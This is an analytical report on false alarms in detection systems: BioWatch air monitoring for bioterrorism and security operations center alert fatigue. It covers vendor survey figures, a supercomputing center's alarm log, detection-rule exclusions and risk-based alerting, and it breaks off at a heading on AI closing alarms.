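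Trust in BioWatch has apparently grown in at least one city despite false alarms. Buttner said that Las Vegas had almost no interest in the program at first. When the city hired a new public health officer, the local coordinator and people from the national office explained the system to the officer and staff. The city's support then became what Buttner called almost total, and by 2016 it wanted more collectors. Explaining what a BAR means apparently raised trust there, whereas trust in the flood simulation described earlier could rise only after a correct warning.

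Other local officials described benefits that don't depend on detecting an attack. Wendy Smith of the Georgia Department of Public Health said that in the early days her state had no plan for responding to a BAR. By 2016 its advisory committee had about 70 members and was the only place in Georgia where all the relevant organizations met to plan for biological threats, including the Zika virus. Julia Gunn of the Boston Public Health Commission said that a negative result had been useful after the Boston Marathon bombing because it took bioterrorism off emergency crews' list of concerns.

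Roger Pollok of San Antonio said that his city had embraced BioWatch and wanted a larger program. He also said that after a BAR, staff would telephone hospitals, check reports of notifiable diseases and consider known threats, and that a BAR alone would not set off a national emergency response. So San Antonio's confidence in the network did not mean that it would act on a BAR immediately. LeClerc's students also reported trust that did not match their decisions.

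These speakers were discussing the program's future in front of its managers, and cities that had lost interest may not have sent anyone. The federal government pays much of the bill. Walter estimated that keeping the system in one more city would cost his program $2 million to $4 million a year. A city might therefore reasonably welcome the equipment without believing it is worth the full cost. Georgia could have formed a committee on biological threats without running air collectors, though the BARs gave its members a reason to meet.

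### Whether it would detect an attack

DHS says that BioWatch can detect a catastrophic attack, which it defines as one large enough to make 10,000 people ill. GAO found that DHS had never worked out how sensitive a collector and its laboratory tests must be to do so. Without that information, a test can show that a detector responds to a certain concentration of an organism, but not whether the detector is sensitive enough to catch an attack of that size.

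DHS relied on four main sets of tests. In 2013, Dugway Proving Ground tested the whole process, from air collection to DNA analysis, by releasing killed agents in a chamber. The agents represented only four of the five groups that BioWatch looks for. The test did not check whether samples decay on the filter over a 24-hour collection period, or whether dust and other material in city air interferes with the analysis. Dugway also measured how well laboratories recover particles from the filter and extract their DNA. Edgewood Chemical Biological Center tested the collector with a stand-in for anthrax and synthetic particles, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tested the DNA analysis alone.

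Measuring one detector's performance, however accurately, wouldn't show how well a city is covered, because coverage also depends on where the collectors are, where the attacker releases the agent and which way the wind blows. DHS used computer simulations to estimate coverage from detector performance, but GAO found gaps in them. One set modeled hypothetical networks with collectors in the best possible places. Another, which DHS used to choose real sites, relied on a 2004 test of a single agent.

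DHS and GAO also disagreed over how to score the simulations. DHS used a measure called fraction of population protected, which gives more weight to attacks that infect more people. GAO preferred the probability of detecting an attack with more than 10,000 casualties. Suppose a simulation includes one attack that infects 200,000 people and one that infects 20,000, and the network detects only the first. DHS's measure would be about 91%, while the probability of detection would be 50%. Someone who hears "91%" may think that the network detects nine in ten catastrophic attacks.

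In its formal reply, DHS agreed with the recommendation to set requirements but said it did have a link between the tests and the size of attacks. It then asked three national laboratories to compare the two measures. Using the newer Dugway data, they found nearly identical results for four outdoor areas, which weakens the objection to DHS's measure, at least outdoors. But the laboratories also concluded that neither measure fully captures whether BioWatch would reduce casualties, and other uncertainties remained, such as how large a dose of each agent makes people ill.

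Walter argued that his critics were asking for the impossible, since no one would let him release a live agent in a city "to prove a point". He also cited a quality program that had analyzed more than 30,400 samples. GAO had noted that such checks use a single amount of killed agent, so they can show that laboratories perform consistently but not how detection declines at lower amounts.

BioWatch can be tested outside a chamber without waiting for a live attack. GAO considered outdoor releases of killed organisms related to the agents the most realistic test available. The Navy had already released a harmless stand-in outdoors, and BioWatch detected it, but the test did not vary the concentration systematically or measure it independently. Repeating the release at many measured concentrations would show how likely BioWatch is to detect the stand-in at each one, without endangering anyone.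 The real agent might behave differently, but the results would still be more informative than one successful detection.

John Fischer, a DHS research director, partly agreed with the critics. When someone at the 2016 workshop asked whether his division received clear performance requirements for the technology it was supposed to develop, he said no, but he expected to have them within a year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) later closed its main recommendation as "not implemented" because it decided that DHS's workshops and laboratory studies did not meet the recommendation's intent.

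### Hours gained and lives saved

DHS told the auditors that "each hour gained in detection translates into lives saved". Sandia modeled this for DHS and found that faster detection would reduce casualties and deaths. But many of its estimates assumed that BioWatch had detected the attack. The expected benefit is the benefit in those estimates multiplied by the chance that BioWatch would detect an attack, which is unknown.

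The benefit also varies by disease. In Sandia's model, a network that takes 36 hours would do about as well as one that takes four against an agent whose symptoms take more than seven days to appear. The model did not account for preventive medicine losing effectiveness with each hour of delay, so it may understate the value of speed against such agents. For some other agents, speed makes little difference to the number of deaths because treatment works well even after people fall ill.

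The delay before treatment includes the time to distribute medicine as well as the time to detect an attack. In a 2005 anthrax study that GAO cites, Wein and Craft modeled one city that detected an attack after two days and took ten days to distribute medicine, and another that detected it after five days and distributed medicine in two. The first city had more deaths despite detecting the attack earlier. A health department that funds faster detection by cutting its capacity to distribute medicine could therefore increase deaths.

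Hesitation delays the response just as slow distribution does. If a BAR arrives after 24 hours and the committee waits two more days for confirmation, the total delay is 72 hours. A detector that is 20 hours faster would cut that to 52, which could help a lot with a fast-acting disease. But an alarm believable enough to persuade the committee to decide within a day would save 24 hours without any new equipment.

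### Faster detectors and more false alarms

DHS began working on an automatic replacement, called Generation-3, soon after BioWatch started. Each device would collect air, test it for DNA and send the result to officials every four to six hours. Faster results would be particularly useful indoors. In a subway, for example, officials might stop trains before they carried an agent through the system. But officials would also have less time to check an alarm before taking expensive action.

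More frequent testing increases the number of false alarms unless the test improves. The existing network usually tests each collector's air once a day, while DHS's proposed system would have run six to eight cycles a day. If each cycle had the same chance of a false positive, the average of 15 BARs a year would rise to between 90 and 120. Some would come from the same patch of airborne bacteria and might arrive in clusters, but officials would still have far more alarms to assess. Local officials raised this concern and said they would need complete confidence in a machine that reports results without human interpretation.

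The devices were also unreliable. A trial system in New York crashed repeatedly in 2008. Later prototypes broke down or needed unplanned maintenance, which testers blamed on traffic fumes and metal dust from train brakes. In 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported that DHS had spent more than $150 million on development and that the first five years of operation would cost an estimated $3.1 billion. DHS cancelled the purchase in April 2014, after concluding that the advantages would not justify the cost of replacing the whole system.

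Estimates of the running cost changed greatly. In 2007 a DHS official told Congress that Generation-3 would probably cost a quarter as much to operate as the existing network, but by 2012 the estimate was about four times as much. DHS's figures for 2015 put a hypothetical automatic system at $96 million a year, excluding the price of the machines, compared with $85 million for the existing network. The automatic system was cheaper only than a manual network that tested three times a day, which would have cost $205 million.

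A smaller program to improve the existing system ended in 2018 because DHS found it neither technically feasible nor affordable. The next replacement effort, Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21), was to use sensors that monitor the air for biological material, with software to pick out unusual readings. GAO's *Biodefense* warned in 2021 that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous agent, which would increase false alarms.

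A DNA test after the sensor could remove many of these false alarms, because pollen doesn't carry the DNA of anthrax. The two tests' errors would be largely independent, unlike those of BioWatch's original tests for tularemia. But a second test can't detect an attack that the first one missed. HSToday reported that technology planned for BD21 detected material simulating dangerous viruses in only eight of 168 attempts, or 5%. If only the samples flagged by that technology went on to a DNA test, the combined system would miss at least 95% of such attacks, however good the DNA test was. In 2019, the House science committee called for an end to BD21 because of these results.

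In late 2021, DHS postponed its decisions on BD21 to allow more time for planning. In January 2022, the office in charge issued new guidance that included a review of DHS's whole role in biodefense. BioWatch was still running in 2025.

### Whether to cover more places and more agents

The DHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), criticized gaps in the network's coverage. Its main findings were that BioWatch had no detection equipment in more than half of the states and could not detect several known threats, according to Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021). The network looked for six of the 14 agents that the government considered threats. WaterISAC's *Biological Threat Agent Detection System Gaps Leave U.S. at Risk of Bioterrorism Attack* adds that vandalism, tampering or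 theft had prevented the collection of air samples on 13 occasions in five jurisdictions. The network could miss an attack that happened during such an interruption. The office that runs BioWatch accepted all four of the audit's recommendations.

One of those recommendations was to use the latest threat assessment to improve detection of more agents. This could close a gap, but each new test may react to harmless relatives of its target that nobody has surveyed, as the tularemia test did. Running the new tests on ordinary city air for a year or more, without alerting officials to the results, would show how often this happens. Adding collectors would also increase the total number of false alarms, though not necessarily the number in each existing city.

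The 2015 auditors wanted DHS to establish what BioWatch could already do before it paid for upgrades. Buttner argued at the workshop that DHS could do both at once. That seems reasonable for cheap improvements, such as a better test for one organism. Doing both at once is riskier for large purchases like Generation-3, because DHS can't tell whether a new system is an improvement without knowing how well the old one detects an attack.

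### What the network would have to achieve

BioWatch had cost about $1 billion by 2012. Whether its yearly cost of about $87 million is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, and estimates of that likelihood are weak. In 2008, the National Academies criticized the methods DHS used to assess bioterrorism risk, especially those for estimating the probability of an attack. As of GAO's 2015 report, DHS had not issued a full assessment since 2010.

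Suppose that saving a life is worth $10 million and that a timely response to a BioWatch alarm would save 1,000 lives in an attack. Both figures are invented. The network would then have to save about nine lives a year on average to cover its cost. If it detected 90% of attacks and officials acted in time on 90% of true alarms, it would break even with one attack every 93 years. If officials acted in time on only 20% of true alarms, it would need one attack every 21 years. Counting planning and cooperation between agencies as benefits would make the network easier to justify, but a cheaper program might provide those too.

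## What security teams say about the alerts they ignore

Officials in the average BioWatch area had about one alarm to consider every two years. A security operations center (SOC) can receive thousands of alerts in a day, so its staff may miss a real one because they never get to it. Companies that sell security software often claim that SOCs ignore most of their alerts. The best-known figures behind this claim come from surveys that ask staff and managers what happens to alerts, not from counts of the alerts themselves.

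### How an alert reaches an analyst

A SOC's central security information and event management (SIEM) software combines signals from its detection tools and puts the resulting alerts in a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of SOC staff. First-line analysts make an initial judgment and either close the alert or escalate it. Second-line analysts investigate escalated alerts, and third-line specialists do forensic work and search for intruders that the tools have missed.

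Most security operations center (SOC) teams are small. The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveys SOCs every year. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of SOCs run around the clock and that the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs is ten. Ten people working 40 hours a week can keep an average of 2.4 on duty at all times, and some of those will be engineers or managers. Among respondents whose SOC handled alert triage, 41% used an outside company for some or all of it.

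### Where the figures come from

The most widely repeated figures come from Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks. Its 2026 report gave an average of 2,992 alerts a day per organization, of which 63% went "unaddressed", according to Channel Insider's *Vectra AI Report Warns AI Gains Aren't Boosting Resilience*. In 2023, the company reported 4,484 alerts a day. One edition of its *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023) describes 67% of them as "ignored", while another says teams "can't deal with" that 67%. "Ignored" suggests that staff chose not to look, perhaps because they distrusted the alerts, while "can't deal with" suggests they had too many to handle.

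SANS surveys often appear beside these figures, but neither of SANS's two main 2025 reports on this subject gives the share of alerts that teams ignore. One is Crowley's, and the other, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), covers the difficulties teams have in detecting and responding to attacks.

| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Result often cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2023 | Vectra AI | About 2,000 analysts | 67% of alerts "ignored" |
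| Lemon, 2025 | Security software companies, including Rapid7 | About 300, judging by the published counts | 73% chose false positives as a main challenge |
| Crowley, 2025 | Elastic, which sells SIEM software | About 450, judging by the published counts | 85% said endpoint alerts were the main trigger for a response |
| Vectra AI, 2026 | Vectra AI | 1,450 practitioners, SOC leaders and decision-makers | 63% of alerts "unaddressed" |

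The change in Vectra AI's figures is hard to interpret because the company surveyed analysts in 2023 and a mix of analysts, leaders and decision-makers in 2026. Managers may know the totals better than analysts do, but they are less likely to know what happened to a particular alert. Other companies' surveys have the same problem. Only 8% of the 1,540 respondents to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) were operators, analysts or incident responders.

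Other estimates vary widely. Vectra AI's *Alert Fatigue in Cybersecurity*, a guide on the company's website, cites a 2026 report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia in which 42% of alerts went uninvestigated. A blurb on Security Boulevard for D3 Security, which sells automated triage, puts the figure at 75%.

Most of the companies behind these figures sell products meant to reduce alert overload. Vectra AI's guide, for example, ends by saying that the company's product can reduce alert noise by up to 99%. The figures may still be accurate, but these companies have more reason to publicize a large backlog than to find out how much of it was harmless.

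### What "unaddressed" could mean

Neither Vectra AI's guide nor its press release gives the question that respondents answered. Respondents may have counted only alerts that nobody opened, or also alerts that software closed or merged with others. Ndichu and colleagues offer a more exact measure, though it still leaves some room for interpretation. Their "uninvestigated rate" is the share of all alerts on which no analyst made a decision.

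Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts in a day. Software closes 500 of them under rules the staff wrote. It merges another 300 into 20 incidents, and analysts examine all 20. Analysts also read 100 alerts individually, and nobody opens the last 100.

| What counts as unaddressed | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither software nor an analyst dealt with it | 100 | 10% |
| No analyst decision, where a decision on an incident covers every alert in it | 600 | 60% |
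| No analyst decision, where a decision on an incident covers only one alert | 880 | 88% |

This SOC could truthfully report any of the three figures. The 10% figure isn't necessarily the right one, because the software may have closed a real attack under a badly written rule. But a manager who hires more analysts to read the 60% of alerts reported as unaddressed would mostly be paying them to recheck alerts that the software had already closed.

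Vectra AI (2026) said in announcing its latest report that 76% of defenders had AI agents or assistants handling more than 10% of their workload. If one of these systems closed an alert, a respondent might count it as either addressed or unaddressed.

The published averages are also hard to reconcile. A SOC that addresses 37% of 2,992 alerts handles about 1,100 a day. Vectra AI's guide cites another survey in which triage took an average of 56 to 70 minutes per alert. At that pace, 1,100 alerts would take at least 1,000 hours of work a day, but a team of ten has about 57 hours available.

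These surveys covered different organizations, and a few very large companies could raise the average number of alerts. Even so, a typical team could not come close to investigating 37% of its alerts at that pace. Either "addressed" includes alerts that were only glanced at or closed automatically, or some of the estimates are badly wrong.

### How the numbers change in retelling

The 73% in Lemon's survey has changed meaning as others repeated it. It comes from the question "What are the main challenges your organization faces in detecting cyber threats?" False positives were the most common answer at 73%, followed by the volume of data at 60% and a lack of skilled staff at 59%. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, so the percentages don't show which problem each person considered the biggest.

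Lemon called false positives "the leading challenge", which is correct in that more people chose them than anything else. Stamus Networks' *2025 SANS Detection & Response Survey*, a sponsor's summary, changed this to 73% of organizations citing false positives as "their top challenge". Vectra AI likewise wrote that 73% of security teams name them as their top detection challenge. A reader of only the later versions could easily conclude that 73% of alerts are false.

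Lemon's own data contradict that conclusion. Another question asked how frequently respondents encountered false positives, with a percentage range for each answer:

| Answer | Share of respondents, 2025 | Share of respondents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequently (over 80%) | 20% | 13% |
| Frequently (41% to 80%) | 42% | 42% |
| Occasionally (15% to 40%) | 30% | 34% |
| Rarely (under 15%) | 8% | 10% |
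| Never | 1% | 1% |

If these ranges refer to the share of alerts that are false, the average answer for 2025 must be between about 38% and 67%, and could not reach 73% even if every respondent's true figure were at the top of the chosen range. Many answers were probably guesses, since only 43% of respondents said their organization tracked its false positive rate.

InfoTrust's *Vectra 2023 State of Threat Detection Report* (2023) also misreports Vectra AI's 2023 figures, combining two separate findings in the statement that "67% of SOC teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts per day". Vectra AI's guide misreports the company's own later figure, listing 2,992, the daily average for a whole organization, as the industry benchmark for alerts per analyst per day. For a team of ten analysts, that would exaggerate each person's share tenfold.

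The same guide cites "SANS 2025" for the claim that 70% of analysts with five years of experience or less leave within three years. Neither Lemon's nor Crowley's report contains this claim. Crowley reports that the most common length of employment in a SOC is three to five years.

Publicity can also make a survey look bigger than it was. *SANS 2025 SOC Survey Exposes Critical Gaps* (MEA Tech Watch, 2025), which announced Crowley's survey, refers to "thousands of practitioners worldwide" and a "vendor-neutral" benchmark. The 2025 results came from about 450 people, and a vendor sponsored the report. SANS may have reached thousands of people over the nine years it has run the survey.

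### The analyst behind "99% false positives"

The 99% figure has circulated widely too. An article on The Hacker News arguing the business case for AI analysts mentioned reports of false positive rates "as high as 99 percent". A promotional item on SecuritySenses stated as fact that analysts spend their days chasing "99% false positive alerts". The figure's best-known academic source is the title of the Oxford study by Alahmadi and colleagues, where it was one person's estimate.

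That person was a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other organizations' networks. In the study's separate survey of 20 practitioners, who may have included some of the interviewees, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. Their estimates of how many alerts were real differed greatly. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, a false alarm rate of 99%, while another said that 50 in 200 were legitimate, a rate of 75%.

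Alahmadi and colleagues attributed most of the 99% to benign triggers (correct detections of harmless activity), but the lead analyst who gave the figure didn't make that distinction in the remark they quote. Their clearest support came from an incident responder at a different company, in Bulgaria, who said benign triggers were usually very common. Their interpretation is plausible, but nobody sorted the first company's alarms by cause.

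The distinction may help explain why two studies disagree. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem, whereas the Oxford participants complained about them. If some people count only the tool's mistakes as false positives and others count every alert that leads nowhere, they could describe similar queues in opposite ways.

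Asking analysts to classify their alarms might not settle this, because they often can't identify the cause. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, the field study with 12 SOC employees described earlier, found that 83% of the judgments were correct but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. Experience and confidence did not predict who explained an alarm correctly. The study used six cases from one SOC, chosen to vary in difficulty, so the 39% may not apply to an ordinary shift. Still, an analyst needs to know the cause to tell a benign trigger from a detector's mistake, and a correct decision to close an alarm doesn't show that the analyst knew it.

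### What analysts want from an alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues drew up five properties that an alarm should have, based on the complaints they heard:

- Reliable: it depends on specific signs of an attack that don't change often. Malware can quickly move to a new internet address, so a rule based on the old one soon stops working.
- Explainable: it tells the analyst why the tool raised it. Some commercial tools give only a one-sentence description and keep the detection rule secret.
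- Analytical: it helps analysts ask further questions and use what they already know about the network.
- Contextual: it takes account of the organization's equipment and business. One team had been caught out when a customer's network went quiet on a Friday because staff there worked different days.
- Transferable: the detection method can adapt to each organization, since activity that is normal in one may be suspicious in another.

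Reliable and transferable alarms should mean fewer false ones. Explanations and context would mainly make each alarm quicker to judge, which also eases overload. A team with 20 hours for triage can examine 100 alerts at 12 minutes each. If better information cuts that time to six minutes, the team can examine 200 without changing the detector.

The interviews also suggest that people can distrust a tool for reasons other than its false alarms. The Bulgarian incident responder said they couldn't have "really high respect" for a tool that did not explain why it had fired, but they did respect alarms that combined evidence from several sources. Another analyst found such alarms effective partly because the team had designed the rules itself. A company that responds to distrust only by raising the alert threshold might therefore lose detections without solving the problem.

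These recommendations have not been properly tested. The researchers did not measure whether alarms with the five properties led to better decisions, and they found their participants through senior managers, mostly in Britain and in the security industry. In the later field study, some participants complained of missing information even though they had all the tools they needed. Adding context to an alert may not help much if analysts don't use what they already have.

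### What staff can report from experience

Surveys and interviews are good evidence that SOC staff find alerts burdensome. In an earlier Vectra AI survey, reported in PR Newswire's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools*, 81% of practitioners reported spending more than two hours a day sorting through security events, and 60% said vendors sold tools that produced too much noise. In the company's 2026 survey, 71% said they set aside important security tasks at least two days a week. The exact percentages may depend on who answered, but the Oxford researchers, who had no product to sell, heard the same complaint. In their survey, 12 of 20 people found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

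Staff can also describe how they cope, although they may leave out habits that would embarrass them. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts under pressure write broad suppression rules, skim alerts by severity and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Each habit saves time but makes it easier to miss an attack that looks minor. In the Oxford survey, 47% said they processed alerts by severity rating and 58% said they used their knowledge of normal network activity. A manager can use such answers to identify which alerts are likely to wait longest, then check a few old ones at random to see whether the habit is dangerous.

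Reports of burnout are harder to connect to false alarms. Vectra AI cites surveys by two other security companies in which 63% and 76% of SOC analysts reported burnout. Alerts probably contribute, but so may night shifts, small budgets and managers who judge analysts by how many tickets they close. Crowley found that 62% of SOC professionals thought their organization was doing too little to keep its best staff. In Splunk's *State of Security 2025* (2025), nearly half of respondents said they spent more time maintaining their tools than defending the organization. Fewer alerts would not fix poor management, and a one-time survey can't separate the effects of poor management from those of false alarms. It also misses people who have already quit, and perhaps those too busy to answer.

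Academic research also depends heavily on self-reports. The field study reviewed 257 documents and found 55 user studies, of which 34 used interviews and only seven were field exercises. A 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues organizes the research by how people and AI share the work, while the 2026 review by Ndichu and colleagues follows an alert from filtering to investigation. The 2026 review covered 87 core studies of AI methods for handling alerts and found that only a few had evidence from working SOCs. It cites industry reports for the scale of the problem, so a vendor's figure repeated in an academic paper isn't independent confirmation.

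Opinion surveys cannot establish what share of alerts staff ignore. Analysts remember the alerts they opened better than those they never saw, and managers may rely on a dashboard that has its own way of counting alerts closed by software. To calculate the share, a SOC would need to record whether a person, a rule or nobody handled each alert, and whether the alert was merged with another.

Surveys are even weaker evidence on missed attacks. The BetaNews headline *71 percent of organizations may have been breached and not know it* comes from Vectra AI's 2023 survey, in which 71% of analysts said their own organization might have been compromised without their knowledge. The figure is a share of analysts, not organizations, and several analysts could work for the same one. It also doesn't count breaches, since even an analyst at a well-defended company could honestly agree that an undetected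 breach was possible.

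## What security alert logs show

Software logs each alarm as it happens, so nobody has to remember or estimate how many there were. But the log doesn't show which alarms were real. To find out, someone has to match them with attacks, and organizations seldom let outsiders see records of alarms or attacks.

### Four years at a supercomputing center

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, did let researchers see both. The nine members of its SOC protect thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115.6 million alarms that the center's network monitor raised on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. They had no access to alarms from the center's other tools, so the total was higher.

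The monitor raised about 135,000 alarms a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By the later period, the SOC had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocked the source of some alarms. The earlier figure also includes an unusual wave of scanning by infected machines in 2018. The router handled 45% of the later alarms, leaving about 13,800 a day for the staff. If all nine people worked 40 hours a week and did nothing else, they would have about 13 seconds for each alarm.

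Yang and colleagues took their list of real attacks from the SOC's own forensic reports. These covered 227 successful attacks over 20 years, 11 of them while the alarm log was running. To link alarms to an attack, the researchers looked for the same internet addresses on the same day. They counted an alarm as a failed attempt if the router had blocked it and they knew of no harmless explanation. Two SOC analysts helped them identify benign triggers, and they counted only the clear cases. The later period breaks down like this:

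| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.008% if only successful attacks count as threats, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The lower figure is more useful to an analyst deciding what to investigate, because about 97% of the failed attempts were network scans that the router had already blocked.

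Even the lower figure depends mostly on one attack, which caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alarms, while two other attacks caused the remaining 13. Without those 1,101 alarms, about one alarm in 1.1 million would have come from a successful attack.

The benign triggers support the Oxford interviews, in which analysts blamed harmless activity for most of their false positives. About 94% of these triggers came from three sources: security companies that NCSA had hired to test its defenses, failures in the monitor's logging, and outside websites hosted on NCSA machines. But a message about a logging failure doesn't suggest an attack, and leaving out such informational messages reduces benign triggers from 49% of all alarms to about 30%.

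Poor record-keeping made harmless activity hard to recognize. The most persistent "attacker" in the log, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the router and had not documented.

The total also depends on how the software groups events. The monitor combines a scan of many machines into one alarm. When Yang and colleagues counted each targeted machine separately, the total for the later period rose from 14.4 million alarms to 49.5 million.

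### Attacks that raised no alarm

Seven of the 11 attacks raised relevant alarms. For two of those seven, the only evidence is the incident report, because the log entries are missing, as Yang and colleagues explain in their conference slides. The other four attacks raised no relevant alarms. Users reported two of them, and other tools or outside parties found the other two. With so few attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 35% to 85%.

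Most alarms came from what attackers did after breaking in, especially when they used the machine to scan others or guess passwords. The monitor missed attackers who stole a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails. It also had trouble detecting logins with stolen passwords, because NCSA's legitimate users log in from all over the world. A company that allows connections only from its own offices might catch more of these logins.

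The noisy attack shows that analysts can be slow to notice even a conspicuous signal. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through an account that had no password, and two minutes later downloaded malicious software. Neither step raised an alarm, but the server then began scanning other machines and set off 1,100 alarms before an analyst noticed at 7:11 and cut it off. By comparison, an average NCSA machine sets off 0.14 alarms in four hours.

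This delay is more likely due to understaffing at night than to distrust. The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer people on duty outside working hours. In the forensic reports, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC most often discovered attacks between 8 and 10 in the morning. It made the most discoveries on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays.

Ranking machines by how unusual their alarms were would probably have drawn attention to this server sooner. Yang and colleagues tried a score based on how rare each type of alarm was, and all three attacks from the later period stood out. Three attacks are too few to show that the score would work in general.

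New rules helped when an attack had set off no alarm to rank. One intruder used NCSA's computers to generate cryptocurrency without setting off an alarm, so the SOC wrote a rule for that activity. When someone later misused an internal account in the same way, an alarm revealed it, the only relevant one among almost 25,000 that day.

### Suppression rules that nobody removes

A suppression rule can be an exception inside a detection rule that makes the rule ignore a particular program or user. Private companies rarely publish their rules, but SigmaHQ, a public collection that many organizations copy from, keeps a record of every change. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) uses that record to study what happens to these exceptions, which it calls exclusions.

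One rule in the collection flags programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords can be found. A standard Windows program kept setting it off, so in 2021 a maintainer made a one-line change that added the program to the rule's list of exceptions.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules between December 2016 and April 2026. They classified the changes with a fixed test and checked it against 120 changes that one of them had labeled by hand. Among the changes the labeler could classify, the test was right about 83% of those it flagged as new exclusions. The study has no data on alarms or attacks, so it can't show how many false alarms the exclusions prevented or how many attacks they hid.

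Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Among the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and only 37 ended up broader. About 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. When maintainers removed one, they usually did so within a year.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest a plausible reason, which is that people review a rule when it raises a bad alarm, and an exclusion prevents the alarms that would make someone reconsider the exclusion. Maintainers also didn't seem to prioritize the riskiest cases. Where a rule was the only one covering an attack technique, 63 of 71 exclusions (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) elsewhere. Seventy-one cases are too few to rule out a modest difference, but these exclusions clearly did not get much extra attention.

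Like a higher threshold, each exclusion reduces false alarms but can also hide real attacks. Maintainers decide on exclusions one at a time, and nobody decides how many attacks it is acceptable to miss in total. If each exclusion hid 1% of the attacks that a rule would otherwise catch, 27 exclusions would hide about 24%.

One SigmaHQ rule has acquired 27 exclusions. It looks for programs that load part of the Windows backup system, as ransomware does just before it encrypts files. Of these exclusions, 24 are still in force, and the other three were only respelled. One exclusion exempts everything in the "Program Files" folder, where most Windows software is installed. According to a comment, users should replace the folder with the specific programs they need to exempt, but the published rule has contained the broad version for three and a half years.

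The 1% in this example is invented, and the actual loss from a precise exclusion may be close to zero. Naming the exact backup program that causes false alarms adds information to the rule, so the rule may get better at separating attacks from ordinary activity, which a higher threshold can't achieve.

The danger of an exclusion depends on how easily an attacker could qualify for it. An attacker without special privileges could qualify for 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location just by giving a program the right name. About 12% were both this easy to exploit and broad, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend reviewing those first. They found no evidence that anyone had exploited these gaps, but they cite earlier experiments in which Uetz and others evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network.

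They also suggest giving each exclusion a review date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. A working SOC may already do this, and its exclusions may last longer or shorter than SigmaHQ's. Organizations also use very different rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe a study by Vermeer and colleagues that followed 130,000 network rules across hundreds of monitored networks and found almost no overlap between organizations.

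### Adding up weak signals

Risk-based alerting reduces the number of alerts without silencing any rule. Each alarm adds points to the score of the user or machine involved, and an analyst gets an alert only when the total passes a threshold. For example, suppose a crashing PDF reader scores 20 points, a new user account 30 and unusually heavy outgoing traffic 30, and the threshold is 70. If all three happen on one machine in a day, the total of 80 produces an alert, but if they happen on three different machines, no total exceeds 30 and the analyst gets no alert.

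Companies that use the method have reported large reductions in alerts, including one of 80% and another of 800-fold. These figures are anecdotes from practitioners, and they don't measure how many attacks the system stopped reporting.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alarms. They scored each alarm by what else had happened around it and ranked the alarms, which let them compare every possible threshold. Seven sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from 44 servers at a real company and contained 15,060 alarms from about a week. All the attacks were staged, so the researchers could label alarms as true or false with some confidence.

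The most useful clue was several different types of alarm on the same machine within an hour. A burst of alarms within a minute also helped. With all five clues combined, a randomly chosen true alarm ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. The figure was 72% when ranking by the severity level in each rule. The rarity of an alarm type did no better than chance overall, although a rarity score had picked out all three attacks at NCSA. One difference is that the NCSA score added up all the types of alarm on a machine, so machines with more types tended to score higher.

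The two sets with the smallest share of true alarms, both from test networks, show what an analyst would find by reading only the top tenth:

| Set | All alarms | True alarms | Found by risk score | Found by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS | 9,186 | 44 | 43 | 29 |
| DEDALE | 1,819 | 51 | 50 | 8 |

In AIT-ADS, the analyst would still read about 876 false alarms to find the 43 true ones, a false alarm ratio of 95%. The method saves a great deal of work there, but it may not make the analyst trust the alerts much more.

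Each of these sets contains a single long attack that set off dozens of alarms, so missing one true alarm would not mean missing the attack. An attack that sets off only one alarm is harder to find this way. The misuse of NCSA's computers for cryptocurrency might have ranked low, since it caused neither a burst nor a variety of alarms. A patient attacker could also wait between steps so that the points never accumulate, though Uetz and colleagues note that even a single step often triggers several rules.

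The best version uses alarms from before and after an event, so ranking an alarm can mean waiting half an hour. When the researchers ranked alarms immediately, the average score fell from 92% to 75%, and in DEDALE it fell from almost 100% to 60%.

### Letting AI close alarms

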